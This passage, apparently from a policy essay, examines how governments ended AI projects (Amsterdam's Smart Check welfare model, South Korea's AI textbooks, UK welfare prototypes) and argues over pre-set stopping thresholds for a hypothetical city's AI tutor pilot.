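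Eliasson is uneasy about what politicians might conclude from this, and asks whether it is ethical to advise them to impose unpopular policies on the grounds that voters will later accept them. Opponents of the invented city's tutor could fairly make the same complaint about a pilot, because a year of use might make teachers fond of the tutor whether or not pupils learned anything. The city should therefore base its rule on the test and treat any rise in approval as a separate finding. Approval is also weaker evidence about schools than about roads, because parents can't see a gain of 0.15 standard deviations the way drivers can see an empty street.

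### Three AI projects that ended

Amsterdam's city government built a model called Smart Check to reduce needless investigations of welfare applicants. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to pick out the applications most likely to contain serious errors. The city estimated that the model could save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

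An early version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, and in 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly any better at finding errors.

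In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. The city had said beforehand that it would judge the model on bias and on whether it did better than the city's caseworkers, but not how much bias would be too much. In the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that Dutch authorities use, the city said only that it would determine afterwards whether the new way of working was better.

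Amsterdam had criteria, a short pilot and a working alternative, but no threshold, and the sponsor made the decision itself. The city seems to have stopped because carrying on would have been politically damaging. Groot Wassink said that it would have been very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised it. They could have done so because the city had tested for bias and reported what it found. It had also given its code to journalists who asked for it, which is more than most sponsors would do.

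In March 2025 the South Korean government introduced AI textbooks nationally in English, maths and computing for some year groups, and planned to add other subjects later. It had budgeted $760 million over three years to train teachers in digital technology, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). The rollout was not a pilot in Jowell's sense, and nobody had specified which results would end it.

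In December 2024, before any lessons had used AI textbooks, South Korea's National Assembly voted to class them as supplementary materials, which schools would not have to adopt, but the acting president vetoed the law. Only 30-odd per cent of schools adopted them in the first half of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed*. After a change of government, the Assembly passed a similar law on 4 August, which removed "the legal and financial foundations" for using AI textbooks in schools, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025).

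South Korea's AI textbooks had lasted one semester, and the government had not set up a comparison that could show in time whether to keep them. Yoo (2025) reports in *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters* that supporters of the law called it a necessary pause to a hasty launch, while critics called it a waste of a major investment. Neither side had to say what evidence would change its mind.

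Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the welfare system, stopped its projects much more quietly. In January 2025 the Guardian reported, based on freedom-of-information requests, that ministers had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes. One was meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work and another to speed up disability payments. The department's annual report had described both as successful tests only months earlier.

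Dropping a weak prototype is sensible, and prototypes should be easy to drop. But the department lost most of the credit it could have earned for doing so. A short public notice for each project, giving the reason for stopping, would have made the department's next favourable result easier to believe.

All three sponsors managed to stop, so these cases do not support the strong version of Wallsten's argument, but they do fit the weaker version. Few people depended on the British prototypes, and Amsterdam stopped within months, before caseworkers relied on the model. The Korean textbooks did have a constituency in their publishers, who had invested about 800 billion won by the estimate in Financial News (2025), and it took a change of government to override them.

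### The case against reversal rules

Several people who worked on Smart Check thought the city gave up too soon and wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Some of its faults looked fixable. Lighthouse Reports found that the city could easily have cut needless investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged somebody. The new bias was harder to explain. The project had cost about €500,000, so by the city's projection a working model would have paid for itself in under three months. The projection was probably too hopeful, but an extra year might still have been worth the money.

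The city also went back to caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a bit like no decision". A threshold for stopping should compare the AI with the service that would replace it. Had Amsterdam promised to stop if the model was more biased than its caseworkers, it would have had to measure both at the same time, which it apparently could not do. The Pulitzer Center reported that a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old first screening, which left nothing to compare it with.

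The advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates had a strong case against giving the experiment more time. In March 2022 it had told the city to abandon the experiment, because the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Another year would have meant more people facing wrongful investigations so that the city could improve its software. But Amsterdam had earlier tested the model on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and could have done so again. A reversal rule can end a tool's use on live cases while letting its developers keep working on it.

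AI products improve quickly, so a permanent stop would look foolish. The invented city's rule should therefore end one deployment of one version and set conditions for reconsidering the product. A new version that did much better on the 400 fixed questions might justify a new pilot, but it should not go straight into 30 schools.

Korean publishers that had invested in AI textbooks protested that politicians were scrapping the policy "without proper verification", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Redefined as 'Educational Materials'*. Their complaint was fair, although the government had also introduced the policy without much verification. A company that knows a contract might end after a year will probably charge more for it, and some companies won't bid at all. The city could offer a fixed payment if the rule ends the deployment, large enough to cover the cost of setting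 up in 30 schools. That would cost less than cancelling a contract for 500 schools. If the Korean publishers had seen such a rule in advance, they could have decided how much to risk.

The most awkward objection is that a rule gives people a reason to interfere with the pilot. Suppose the tutor raises scores by 0.15 in schools that use it, but teachers in 10 of the 30 schools leave it switched off because they want it gone. Their pupils still count in the tutor group, so the true average effect falls to 0.10. The chance of continuing after the first trial drops from 84 to 50 per cent, and the chance of stopping rises from 2 to 16 per cent. The sponsor can also interfere, for example by sending its best trainers to struggling schools in May.

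Treating every unused tutor as sabotage would be unfair. About a fifth of the English teachers offered the lesson planner Aila never used it, and they had no rule to exploit. If teachers dislike a tool enough to ignore it, the city needs to know before buying it for everybody.

The city and the union could instead agree on a minimum level of use, such as one lesson a week in at least 24 of the 30 schools. If the schools fell short and the estimate was below 0.05, the city would repeat the trial rather than stop, so opponents who switched the tutor off could delay a decision by a year at most. The repeat's result would stand whatever the level of use, because a tutor that teachers in two separate groups of schools had declined to use would be a poor purchase for the other schools, even if it could have helped pupils.
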